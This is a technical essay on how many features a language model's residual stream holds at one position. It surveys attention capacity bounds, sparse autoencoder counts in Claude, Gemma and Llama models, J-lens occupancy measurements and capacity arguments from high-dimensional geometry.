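Intermediate results in a calculation may be short-lived. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, follows one such calculation with the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. For each layer, the researchers measured how small changes in the residual stream affect the last layer's vectors at the same and later positions, then averaged the effects over 1,000 prompts. This gives a matrix that converts a vector into scores for vocabulary tokens. A high score means the vector generally makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later.

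Researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They then used a lens to read the residual stream vector at "ook", in the middle of "crookedly", at different layers. The earlier readable layers gave "arithmetic" and "math". Later layers gave "nine", the value of 3², and then "seven", the answer. The final layers gave "edly", the next piece of the word being copied.

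Each step uses the previous step's result, so "nine" has no obvious use after the subtraction. In a companion test, the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the same sentence, and "orange" was the top word over a range of layers. The concept lasted longer with no calculation to replace it.

The lens only ranks words. "Nine" may still be in the vector after "seven" overtakes it, so the example doesn't show that the model erased "nine". The lens also mostly covers single-token concepts, and its output is hard to interpret in roughly the first third of the model.

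### Reconciling long and short lifetimes

Distinguishing a layer's dictionary from the features active on a particular token resolves part of the conflict. Suppose a feature for city names is active only at layer 5 on one token and only at layer 20 on another. It belongs to both layers' dictionaries, so it looks persistent across tokens, but it lasts for one layer each time. Lawson and colleagues found much the same pattern. Matching latents by direction mainly measures how much the dictionaries overlap, which affects *N* but not the number of features active at one site.

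The results still conflict for individual tokens, where the shared dictionary makes lifetimes look shorter and the crosscoder makes them look longer. Typical lifetimes probably lie between the two results, with a wide spread. The pieces of a word can become unreadable within a few layers, while a concept the model has to keep available may last through much of its depth.

If each feature in the 64-layer example were needed for 16 layers instead of four, the load would be about 320, and even perfect erasure would leave a reading error of 0.28.

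None of these tools directly measures whether later computations use a feature. To measure a feature's lifetime, an experimenter would have to remove it after each layer in turn and find the last layer at which the removal still changes a later computation, whether at the same position or a later one. The sorting study did something close to this for whole attention and MLP outputs in two-layer networks.

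## Tasks that force many features into one position

A transformer can spread the information it needs over many token positions instead of gathering it in one vector. In the Eiffel Tower prompt, the tower's height could stay at the "Tower" position without being copied to "of". Some tasks require the information to be gathered in one position, so the number of features active at that site has to grow with the size of the task.

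### Leaving information where it was read

An attention head computes a *query* from the vector at the current position, and a *key* and a *value* from the vector at each position it can read. (An MLP's keys and values are learned weights, whereas a head computes its own from the text.) The inner product of the query with each key gives a score. The head converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, strongly favouring the highest scores, and adds the weighted average of the values to the current vector. That vector therefore has to hold only a description of the information to look for and, afterwards, the information the head retrieves.

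Delayed recall shows how much this saves. Suppose a text lists 1,000 people's answers to a yes-or-no question, followed by requests for those answers in an unpredictable order. A recurrent network, which reads from left to right and keeps a single state of fixed size, must hold all 1,000 answers, which take 1,000 bits, in that state when the list ends, since the requests may be for any of them. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) proves more generally that with *N* inputs, about half of them values and half requests, the state needs at least (*N* − 1)/2 bits. The requirement is still proportional to *N* if the network reads the text a fixed number of times.

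A transformer can leave each answer at its own position. To retrieve one answer, it has to identify one position out of 1,000, which takes about 10 bits. The model still stores keys and values for all 1,000 positions, so its total memory grows with the length of the text, but no single vector has to hold all the answers.

This works only while the earlier positions remain readable. A model that compresses old text into a fixed-size summary has the same problem as the recurrent network. The order of the layers also matters, because attention in layer 10 reads earlier positions as they stood after layer 9. If an earlier position computes a result in layer 20, later positions can't read it until layer 21. A position that needs the result sooner must compute it again, unless the model has written it out as text, which enters at the first layer.

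Some context does reach later positions. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on one layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They measured how strongly the residual stream still pointed along a latent's direction some tokens after the latent was active. The signal faded more slowly in ordinary documents than in sequences made of sentences from unrelated documents.

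They then trained an autoencoder that learns a decay rate for each of its 16,384 latents. Most latents faded quickly, and a small group lasted much longer. A probe using only the slowest-fading latents identified the subject of the text nearly as well as one using latents chosen for that purpose with labelled examples. The subject of a document therefore probably adds to *k* at many positions. Attention may copy it forward, or later words on the same subject may activate it again.

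### Asking for many items at once

Sanford and colleagues also define a task that does fill one vector. In *sparse averaging*, each of *N* positions holds a list of *q* positions and a short data vector z of *d*′ numbers. The output at each position is the average of the data vectors at the positions on its list. If *q* is 3 and the list at position 8 is 2, 5 and 7, the output there is (z₂ + z₅ + z₇)/3.

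They prove two bounds for a single attention head with an MLP before it. Here *m* is the width of the vector that enters attention, and *p* is the number of bits in each of its entries.

- A width of order *d*′ + *q* log *N* is enough for any accuracy ε, with *p* of order log((*q*/ε) log *N*).
- If *m* × *p* is below a certain constant times *q*, no such head can get every average to within 1/(2*q*). This holds for large enough *q* and for *N* of at least 2*q* + 1.

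The required width therefore grows with the number of items requested, *q*, but only logarithmically with the length of the text, *N*. If numbers have unlimited precision, a width of order *d*′ + *q* is enough for any *N*.

The proof of the first bound builds the head in three steps.

1. Give every position a random key of length 1.
2. For every possible list, store a query whose inner product is exactly 1 with each key on the list and at most ½ in size with every other key. A result from compressed sensing guarantees that such queries exist at a width of order *q* log *N*.
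3. Multiply the query by 2 ln(4*N*/ε), rounded up, before the head converts scores into weights.

With 1,000 positions, three of them listed, and an accuracy of 0.1, the multiplier is 22. Each listed position gets a weight proportional to e²², and any other position gets at most e¹¹, about 60,000 times smaller. The 997 unlisted positions together receive less than 0.6% of the weight, and each listed one receives about a third.

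A query of this kind holds *q* pointers, each equivalent to a feature such as "position 5 is wanted". The simplest way to build it is to add the *q* keys. The earlier estimate for random directions then applies, and a vector of width 4,096 can hold about 37 pointers into a text of a million tokens.

That estimate holds for typical lists. To guarantee that sums of fixed directions work for every list, the width would have to be nearly proportional to *q*². Sanford and colleagues need only *q* log *N* because their MLP adjusts the query for each list to correct for interference in advance. This requires more parameters, which their theorem doesn't account for. With 1,000 positions, there are about 166 million lists of three, and the MLP stores a query for each.

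### Why the request takes up the room

The lower bound comes from a communication problem. Alice and Bob each have *q* bits and want to know whether they both have a 1 in the same position. No fixed procedure can always settle this with fewer than *q* bits of messages.

Bob writes his bits into *q* pairs of positions. The first position of each pair always holds −1, and the second holds +1 if his bit is 1 and −1 if it is 0. Alice lists the second position of each pair where her bit is 1 and the first where it is 0. The values at the listed positions average −1 if she and Bob have no 1 in common and at least −1 + 2/*q* if they do. A head accurate to 1/(2*q*) can tell these cases apart. Alice could therefore send Bob the vector at her position, which has *m* × *p* bits, and he could work out whether they have a 1 in common. If *m* × *p* were much smaller than *q*, they would have solved the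 problem with fewer bits than it requires.

Alice's message contains her list and none of Bob's values. Her list fills the vector, while the answer is a single average made up of *d*′ numbers, however long the list is.

A counting argument extends this to the whole residual stream, with any number of heads. Two different lists must produce different vectors at the position that outputs the average, since otherwise the model would return the same average for both. The vector must therefore hold at least enough bits to specify the list. Choosing 100 items from 100,000 tokens takes about 1,136 bits, and choosing them from a million tokens takes about 1,468, so making the text ten times as long raises the minimum by only 29%.

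Adding heads relaxes the limit on each head's query, since ten heads can retrieve ten items each. This matters in practice because Sanford and colleagues compare *m* with the 128 dimensions of an attention head in the largest GPT-3 model, whose MLPs operate on 12,288 dimensions.

A fully connected network that reads the whole sequence at once does far worse than attention, because its first layer needs a width of at least *Nd*′/2. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (2024) extends this kind of lower bound from the worst case to the average error on random inputs. Training can find the attention solution, at least on a small scale. With 20 positions and lists of three, Sanford and colleagues trained a head whose attention weights resembled those of their construction.

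Other positions can hold some of the features if the request is split across tokens. If *q* separate tokens each name one item, each token needs one pointer and fetches one value, and the last token averages the results with equal weights. Extra layers help less, because a model that fetches half the items in one layer and half in the next must still keep the second half of the list in the vector until the next layer. Written-out reasoning reduces what the model must hold while it works, because the model can add one item at a time and write down the running total.

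### Keeping the values apart

An average merges *q* values into one, so a task that needs the values separately puts more into the vector. In one such task, also from Sanford and colleagues, every position holds a whole number, and the model must decide for each number whether any two others can be added to it to give a multiple of some fixed number.

One layer is enough if the other two numbers are at most *K* positions away. It copies the 2*K* + 1 nearby numbers to the current position, each into its own dimension, and an MLP then checks every pair. The width grows in proportion to *K* log *N*. If the three numbers can be anywhere, a single layer fails unless *m* × *p* times the number of heads grows almost in proportion to *N*.

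Finding *pairs* that add up to a multiple takes only three dimensions, however long the text. A second layer can therefore remove the need for most of the dimensions when the problem splits into pairs. If the two partners are always neighbours, for example, the first layer can add each number to the one after it and leave the sum at that position. The second layer then looks for a single matching sum, so three dimensions are again enough.

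Sanford and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that stacking layers does not solve the general problem efficiently without such a hint. A model could solve it slowly by writing out its reasoning. For a given number, it would write the sum of that number and each of the others, one per line. Each sum would then need only one partner.

They think problems that really involve triples are rare in language. A subject, verb and object usually stand close together, and a model can join two of them before adding the third.

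Binding entities to their attributes can usually be spread across positions in the same way. In "Anna is a doctor in Rome. Ben is a pilot in Oslo.", the model can store "doctor" and "Rome" at a position in Anna's sentence and "pilot" and "Oslo" at one in Ben's. To answer where the pilot lives, it then needs one pointer and retrieves one city, so the number of features it must carry at the question doesn't depend on how many people the text describes. The model can't change earlier vectors, so if Ben moves to Bergen, the new city is stored at a later position and the model has to use the more recent city.

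When one vector must represent the whole scene, for example because the model has compressed the passage into it, the number of features it must carry grows with the number of people. As with the red square and the blue circle, a sum of names and cities wouldn't show who lives where, so the model needs features for combinations, such as "the second person lives in Oslo".

Suppose each person has four attributes and there are 1,000 possible attribute values. Five people then require 20 active features from a dictionary of 5,000. In the idealised case with random directions, about 13 people would fill a vector of width 4,096. If the same information were written out as a table with one line per person, each position would need only a few features.

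### Carrying a whole search in one vector

In *continuous reasoning*, a model takes its final vector as the next input, instead of a token chosen from that vector. This lets it represent several possibilities at once, but they all have to fit in the same vector.

*Emergence of Frontier Superposition* (Gu and Fu, 2026) studies this on graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by one-way links. The model starts at one node and must name a node it can reach in a given number of steps. In a design that Zhu and colleagues worked out by hand in 2025, the vector is the equally weighted sum of the directions of all the nodes reached so far. At each step, attention compares this vector with the starting node of every link, gives high weights to links that start at a node in the sum, and adds the directions of the nodes they lead to. The residual connection keeps the nodes already in the sum.

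The load depends on how many links leave each node and on how many steps the search has taken. If the links never lead back to a node already reached, the vector must hold this many nodes:

| Steps taken | Two links per node | Four links per node |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 21 |
| 3 | 15 | 85 |
| 4 | 31 | 341 |
| 5 | 63 | 1,365 |

Gu and Fu's theory assumes a width of at least the number of nodes held at once times the logarithm of the number of nodes in the graph. The required width grows the same way in the estimate for typical combinations of features. For a million nodes and a width of 4,096, that estimate allowed 37 active features, enough for four steps if each node has two links but only two if each has four. Each step multiplies the number of nodes held, so with four links per node, one more step takes about four times the width.

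Attention must also become more selective as the search goes on. After normalisation, each of *k* nodes contributes only 1/√*k* to the vector, so the scores of the right links shrink. The attention weights must grow in proportion to √*k* to compensate.

Gu and Fu trained small networks on three-step searches, with an average of two links per node. The full network answered correctly 92.5% of the time. Networks without normalisation scored about 91%, and those that also lacked the residual connection scored 84.4%, about seven percentage points lower.

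Removing the residual connection had a larger effect on the vector when normalisation stayed in place, reducing the cosine similarity between the vector and the intended sum after the first step from 0.91 to 0.27. Attention adds only the newly reached nodes, so without the residual connection the older ones disappear. If the set of nodes doubles at each step, even perfect attention could reach a similarity of only 0.71 without that connection.

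The networks came closer to the full sum when training corrected the vector after every step. The vector's similarity to the intended sum was then 0.69 at the last step measured, compared with 0.37 when training corrected only the final vector. Each setting had a single training run.

These graphs had 50 nodes and the networks were 64 dimensions wide, so every node could have its own perpendicular direction. The experiments show that training can produce a vector that holds several nodes at once, but they don't test whether the search still works when directions overlap and interfere. Gu and Fu treat a sum of search nodes as mathematically distinct from features in superposition.

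A model could avoid part of this load. When no link leads back, only the newest nodes can extend the search. A model that erased the older ones would hold 16 nodes instead of 31 after four steps with two links per node, though it would lose its record of the nodes it had already visited. It could also use several vectors per step and divide the nodes among them. A model that reasons in words can reduce the load most, by writing each node it reaches as a separate piece of text and using attention to look up the ones it needs. No position then has to hold the whole set, but for five steps with two links per node, the model must write out 63 nodes instead of producing five vectors.

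## Measurements of how many features are active at once

A search or a long list of requests can fill one vector with features, but most text doesn't. Researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders to find out how many features are active in a trained model on ordinary text.

### How an autoencoder yields two numbers

A sparse autoencoder has many latents, each with its own reading weights eᵢ, bias bᵢ and direction wᵢ. It processes an activation vector x from one layer in two steps.

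1. The encoder computes a value for every latent, fᵢ = max(0, x·eᵢ + bᵢ). Most of these values are zero.
2. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value and adds up the results, plus a constant vector. The sum is the reconstruction of x.

Training brings the reconstruction close to x while keeping most latents at zero. For example, a good autoencoder might rebuild the vector at the token "Canada" from four active latents, one each for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

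The length of the list stands in for *M*, and L0, the average number of active latents per token, stands in for *k*. The experimenter fixes the length before training and also controls L0. Some designs penalise the total value of the latents, and a heavier penalty lowers L0. Others set L0 directly by keeping only the *K* strongest latents for each vector, or an average of *K* per vector across a batch.

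### Millions of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. They then ran each autoencoder on 10 million tokens and counted the latents that never became active.

| List size | Never active in the sample | Latents in use |
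|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million |
| 4.19 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |

With each list, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. With the longest list, at most one in 40,000 of the latents in use was active on an average token.

L0 stayed below 300 while the number of latents grew 32-fold, as one would expect if *k* depends little on *M*. This is weak evidence, though, because all three autoencoders had the same sparsity penalty and the paper gives only an upper limit for L0. The silent latents are also hard to interpret. Most are probably failures of training, but a sample of 10 million tokens can easily miss a latent for something that occurs less than once in 10 million tokens.

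Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the longest list. To search for a concept, they gave the model a prompt that named it and took the five strongest latents on the last token. A language model then described what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any description matched the concept.

A concept's frequency largely predicted whether it had a latent. The team tested 100 to 200 names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. The chance of finding a latent passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of latents in use. With 12 million latents in use, that is a little less than one mention per 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would get its own latent only in an autoencoder with about a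 billion latents in use. The text used to train the autoencoders was very similar to the model's own training text, so the experiment can't separate what the model learned from what the autoencoder learned.

A concept without its own latent may still be present in the vector. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. The missing boroughs could be combinations of this kind, in which case they add nothing to *M*.

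### Counts on open models

Researchers have since trained many autoencoders on openly available models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its autoencoders come in sizes that include about 16,000, 65,000 and 262,000 latents. Each size has versions with different L0 values, and in the medium-L0 versions 30 to 60 latents are active on an average token.

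*Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas*, an individual's unreviewed release from 2026, reports a far higher count. At layer 8 of a small Gemma 4 model, an average of 1,151 of the 49,152 latents are active, and they explain 97% of the variance. The model's residual stream has 1,536 dimensions, so there are about three active latents for every four dimensions. With so many latents active, a close reconstruction is only weak evidence that they match the model's own features.

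The published figures have spread out since 2024. L0 was below 300 in Claude 3 Sonnet, and later releases include both higher and lower values. None of these autoencoders for open models has close to 34 million latents. Because the autoencoders' designs and settings differ as well as the models, we can't infer a trend in the models themselves from these figures.

### What a wrong L0 does

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) checked autoencoders against a known answer by making artificial activations from features they chose. In their main test, 50 features had perpendicular directions in a 100-dimensional space. Some tended to occur together, others tended to exclude each other, and on average 11 were active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained autoencoders with three settings of L0.

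| L0 in training | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent was a mixture of several features |
| 11 | The latents matched the true features |
| 18 | Many latents were correct, others were mixtures |

The mixtures at the low setting come from the training objective. Suppose two perpendicular features, "Christmas" and "December", are both present with value 1, and the autoencoder may use only one latent. A correct latent for either feature leaves a squared error of 1, while a latent that points midway between them reproduces the whole vector. On a text with only one of the two features, the midway latent leaves an error of 0.5 and the correct latent leaves none. The mixture therefore gives a lower average error if the features occur together in more than a third of the texts that contain either.

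In the test with 50 features, the autoencoder trained at an L0 of 5 had an average squared error of 2.73. One that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built from the true directions, also limited to five active latents, had an error of 4.88. Autoencoders are commonly ranked by reconstruction error at a given L0, which here would favour the trained autoencoder over the one with the true directions. Features that exclude each other are also a problem, because the latent for each then contains a negative amount of the other. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative amount of a Harry Potter feature.

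In a smaller test with five features, two of them active on average, the latents still drifted into mixtures when L0 was set to 1.8, even though training began from the correct solution. In the larger test, raising L0 from 2 to the correct value during training left many latents wrong, while lowering it from 20 gave the right features.

Setting L0 too low therefore spoils the estimates of both *M* and *k*, because the list no longer consists of single features. To look for a better setting in real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how much the latents' directions overlap on average. In the artificial data, the overlap was smallest when L0 was 11. They then trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on one layer each of Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. In both models, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Simple classifiers limited to a few latents also worked best near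 that value, across more than 100 tasks.

By this measure, many published autoencoders have too few active latents, since L0 values below 100 are very common even for large models. But 200 is an indirect estimate, and it may depend on the length of the list. On another layer of Gemma-2-2b, an autoencoder with a different design had its smallest overlap at an L0 of 250 to 300. In some cases the overlap was nearly flat over a wide range, so the method is better at ruling out low L0 values than at finding the right one. There may be no single right L0, because at 750 some latents seemed to be active too often and others too rarely.

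If 200 is about right, it is about eight times the idealised limit for equally strong features in random directions. That limit is about 25 for a list of this length at Llama-3.2-1b's width of 2,048. Both figures can be right, because many of the 200 features may be too weak for a threshold to pick out, and later layers may never need to read them all.

The number of latents counted as active also depends on how one treats weak activations. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a latent's strongest activations nearly always matched its description, but weaker ones matched less closely. The latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, for instance, was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues observed that setting small values to zero can make latents more specific without raising the reconstruction error much. This would lower an L0 of just under 300 without any change to the model.

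### Splitting, absorption and crowding

The autoencoder with a million latents had one latent for San Francisco. The one with four million had two, and the one with 34 million had eleven, each narrower than the original. This *feature splitting* makes the number of latents hard to interpret, because the eleven could be separate features that the smaller autoencoder combined or parts of a single feature. The two larger autoencoders also had latents unlike any in the smallest, such as a group about earthquakes.

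*Feature absorption* also distorts both counts. Paris is a city, so a text about Paris could activate two features, "Paris" and "city". An autoencoder can use one fewer active latent by including the "city" direction in its "Paris" latent and leaving the "city" latent at zero. The reconstruction is equally good and L0 is lower, but the "city" latent no longer activates for every city. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list absorption among the known limitations of sparse autoencoders, along with the mixing of correlated features when an autoencoder has too few latents.

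A common feature can also take up latents that would otherwise represent rare features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) studied this in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* for features that occupy several dimensions, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle. If every feature lies along a single direction and is either present or absent, *n* latents are best used to represent the *n* most common features, one each. Adding latents then captures more features in order of frequency, much as Templeton and colleagues observed.

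When a feature is represented as a circle, the autoencoder can keep reducing its training loss by covering the circle with more latents, each active on a shorter arc. If the feature is common enough, adding another latent to it may reduce the total loss more than adding one for a rare feature would. In one simulation, Michaud and colleagues made the most frequent feature a curved one of this kind and gave every other feature a single direction. An autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because about 97 million latents were used for the curved one.

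Two rates determine how quickly the number of features found grows as latents are added. Suppose the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature falls as *i* to the power −(1 + α), and the loss on each feature falls as the number of its latents to the power −β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the total number of latents. If β is smaller, it grows only as that total to the power (1 + β)/(1 + α). With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, ten times as many latents would find about 5.4 times as many features.

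Neither rate is known for language models. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real autoencoders behave like this, but some of their experiments suggest they may not. When points varied in both their distance from the centre and their position around it, extra latents soon stopped helping. If features in language models have that shape, curved features wouldn't add much to the list.

Being able to describe a latent doesn't prove that it's a real feature either. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

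### The unexplained part

The reconstructions of Claude 3 Sonnet's activations left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. That figure is weak evidence of how many features are missing, because the number depends on how strong they are. If 300 perpendicular features of equal strength account for 65% of the variance, about 160 more of the same strength would account for the rest. If the missing features were a tenth as strong, each would contribute a hundredth as much variance, and it would take about 16,000 of them.

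Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite work suggesting that some of the remaining error is nonlinear and so may not consist of directions, in which case a longer list of directions would not remove it. Allowing more active latents to lower the error isn't a solution in itself, as the count of 1,151 in Gemma 4 illustrates.

### Concepts the model is ready to put into words

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives a count that doesn't depend on training an autoencoder. The J-lens, described earlier, assigns every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. The *J-space* is the set of vectors that can be made by combining a few of these directions.

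To count the directions in use at a site, the researchers looked for the nonnegative combination of *K* J-lens vectors that best reconstructs the activation. They increased *K* until adding another J-lens vector improved the reconstruction less than adding a vector from an equally large set of random directions. This value of *K* is the site's *occupancy*.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, occupancy was near zero through the first third of the layers, then rose to a median of about 25 across positions and stayed there through the middle of the network. At that occupancy, the J-lens vectors never explained more than 10% of the activation variance beyond what random directions explained. The comparison with random directions is needed because any large set of directions would seem to explain some of the variance.

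Twenty-five vectors do not necessarily represent 25 separate ideas. After the model had read only the word "shark", the lens also ranked "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean" highly. In another test, the model read lists of 80 words, and the researchers checked which of the words were in the lens's top 25 at each comma. When the words were unrelated, about six of those already read appeared somewhere in the middle layers, but only one or two at any single layer. When all 80 words belonged to one category, nearly the whole category appeared by the time the model had read the first few, including words it hadn't reached yet. The model was apparently representing the category through its members. When a list switched from animals to colours, the animals mostly dropped out of the top 25 after one colour.

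A part of a vector with little of the variance can still have a large influence on the model's answers. The researchers split the vector for a concept into the part inside the J-space, which had only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, and the part outside. They then asked the model to think of something in a category and name it, and used one of the two parts to substitute a different item. The part inside the J-space brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the part outside, scaled to the same size.

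The J-lens count includes only concepts that the model is ready to put into words and that fit in a single token, so it leaves out much of what a model uses. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke its own lines at about the right place, so it must have tracked their length, but numbers almost never appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the model was asked how many characters a line had. Changing them then changed its answer, but the same change had no effect on where it broke its lines. The line length was active and in use in both tasks, but the count would include it only when the model was asked to report it.

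Removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position across many layers had a similarly selective effect. The model could still judge sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and extract answers from a text nearly as well as before, but its accuracy on questions that chain two facts fell almost to zero. An occupancy of 25 therefore covers only some of the features active at once. Later layers also read others that the model cannot report.

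### A whole text in one vector

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) tests how much a model can get out of a single vector designed for the purpose. The researchers placed one adjustable vector before a text, where a token's embedding would normally go. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted only the vector until the model could predict the text from it. Each text needed its own vector, optimised separately.

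Llama-3.1-8B passed the test with texts of up to 1,568 tokens, and the next length tested was 2,048. To pass, it had to predict more than 99% of tokens correctly, on average over 50 book excerpts, when given the correct preceding tokens at every step. With words drawn at random from a dictionary, the limit was 792 tokens.

The gap arises because a language model can guess much of an ordinary text without the vector. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also measured how many bits of uncertainty the vector removed, which was about 4,900 for the books and 4,500 for the random words. The vector thus supplied a similar amount of information in both cases, far below its theoretical maximum of 65,536 bits.

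Factors other than width also affected the limit. Among models with about a billion parameters, it ranged from 128 to 512 tokens, even though their vectors had the same theoretical capacity. Newer models generally did better.

These results give a lower bound on how much one vector can convey, since a better search might find vectors that work for longer texts. They don't measure how many features are active in ordinary use, because no layer of the model produced the vector and nothing suggests that normal text produces similar ones. According to Kuratov and colleagues, trained encoders, which must produce such vectors from the text in a single pass, reach only about ten tokens per vector without loss.

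The model also doesn't have to read everything in the vector at once. The vector sits at the start of the text, so attention can read from it at each later position, and each position predicts only one token. The vector could also be a code that works as a whole, with no separate feature for each token. Kuratov and colleagues say that the nature of these representations remains largely unclear, so any estimate of the number of features based on the 1,568 tokens would be a guess.

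### The counts side by side

| Count | Model | List size | Number active | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder latents, middle layer | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million to 34 million | Under 300 on average | Up to 35% of variance unexplained, so weak or rare features may be missing |
| Autoencoder latents, every layer | Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters | About 16,000 to 262,000 | 30 to 60 in the medium versions | The experimenters chose the number, and it may be too low |
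| Autoencoder latents at the best-performing L0 | Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b | 32,768 | About 200 | Rests on indirect signs and may depend on list size |
| Autoencoder latents, layer 8 | Gemma 4 E2B | 49,152 | About 1,151 | So many active latents can fit a vector without matching its features |
| J-lens vectors, middle layers | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One per vocabulary token | About 25 (median) | Omits whatever the model isn't ready to express in a single token |
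| Tokens recovered from one optimised input vector | Llama-3.1-8B | None | Up to 1,568 tokens, number of features unknown | Measures what a specially designed vector can convey, not ordinary use |

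## Capacity arguments and the quantity each one counts

Researchers often infer how much a language model can represent from the width of its residual stream. Four such arguments are common, and each uses a true statement about one count to draw a conclusion about another.

### Many concepts in a narrow stream

Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, observe that the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than a model has features to represent. This raises the question, they write, of "how so many concepts can simultaneously coexist as distinct linear directions". Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, similarly ask how a layer with a limited number of neurons can accommodate "a staggering number" of features. It is easy to turn such passages into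 this argument:

1. A model can represent far more features than its residual stream has dimensions.
2. Each feature has its own direction in the stream.
3. The stream must therefore hold all these features at once.

Neither paper draws that conclusion. Pham and colleagues answer their question with superposition, and Beckmann and Queloz add that only a small subset of features is relevant in any one context. The confusion comes from using "coexist" for both directions and feature values. Directions coexist permanently because the weights that write and read them are the same for every text, but feature values coexist in a vector only when the features are active at that site.

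The conclusion therefore rests on a confusion between *N* and *k*. It also leaves out *M*, since not every feature needs a direction at every layer. The claim that each feature has its own direction needs revising too, since a model can represent a red square by adding the directions for "red" and "square".

*M* can still exceed *d* at a single layer. Llama 2 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096. The stream at each position starts as the vector of one token, so if each token's identity counts as a feature, *M* is nearly eight times *d* at that point, while *k* is 1. The 12 million latents in use at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet suggest that *M* can also be far larger than *d* deeper in a model.

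An *M* larger than *d* means only that some of the directions aren't perpendicular. They don't have to be nearly perpendicular, because Garg and colleagues constructed large dictionaries whose directions nearly coincide and which linear readouts can still read. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, is therefore wrong to infer that the millions of features found in Claude 3 Sonnet must be nearly perpendicular.

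A neuron that responds to several unrelated features does not prove that a model is short of dimensions. Shi and colleagues review work by Lecomte and colleagues on small models that had enough dimensions to give every feature its own. Some neurons in these models still responded to several features, because random starting weights had tied those features to the same neuron and training did not separate them.

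### Every direction that fits

The opposite conclusion comes from the geometry of high-dimensional space:

1. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the width.
2. A feature needs only one such direction.
3. The number of directions is therefore the number of features the stream can hold.

The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially only once there are many dimensions. Beckmann and Queloz quote an estimate that a model with 100 dimensions could "easily fit in 100,000 vectors at 88–92 degrees". If this is meant to apply to every pair, it is ruled out by the lower bounds on overlap that Shi and colleagues review. Among 100,000 directions in 100 dimensions, at least one pair must be 5.7 degrees or more away from perpendicular. At most 113 directions could all be within 2 degrees of perpendicular to one another.

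Guha estimated the number of available directions for dozens of open models, in three steps.

1. Measure the cosine similarity between the starting vectors (embeddings) of every two tokens in the vocabulary.
2. Take the mean plus two standard deviations as ε, the overlap that the model tolerates between unrelated directions. Pairs above this limit include related tokens such as "cat" and "cats". For Llama 2 7B, ε is 0.0645.
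3. Calculate how many directions fit if no two overlap by more than ε.

For the last step, the usual formula for random directions gave Llama 2 7B only 277, even with a constant fitted to simulations. That is far below its 32,000 tokens. Guha therefore optimised sets of up to 32,000 vectors to overlap as little as possible, and found that the results closely followed

M = d e^(dε²/C),

with *C* at about 1.29. At a width of 4,096 and a limit of 2 degrees, this gives about 190,000 directions, so the estimate that fails in 100 dimensions is plausible for a real model. A version of the formula with four fitted constants gives about 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B, 6.4 million for Llama 3.1 8B and 120 billion for Llama 3.1 405B.

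These numbers are very uncertain. For Llama 2 7B, the simpler formula gives 2.2 billion directions instead of 40 million, although both formulas fit the optimised vectors well. Small differences in ε change the estimates even more. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B both have a width of 8,192, but their estimates are 8 × 10¹⁵ and 44 million directions. Guha calls the absolute values unreliable for this reason and recommends using them only to compare models.

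The formula also requires that no pair exceed ε, but the method sets ε at two standard deviations above the mean. In a bell curve, about 2% of pairs lie above that point, which is roughly 12 million pairs for 32,000 tokens. The same measurement on random directions at width 4,096 would give an ε of about 0.031, half the value for Llama 2 7B. By this measure, the model's token vectors overlap more than random ones do, so the low figure of 277 is not evidence that training packs directions better than chance.

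Even an exact count would not support the conclusion, because capacity, as Guha says, "bounds geometric possibility, not realized usage". In many smaller models, the token vectors overlap so much that the formula gives no usable estimate. Guha also acknowledges that the extension from token vectors to features at later layers is a hypothesis.

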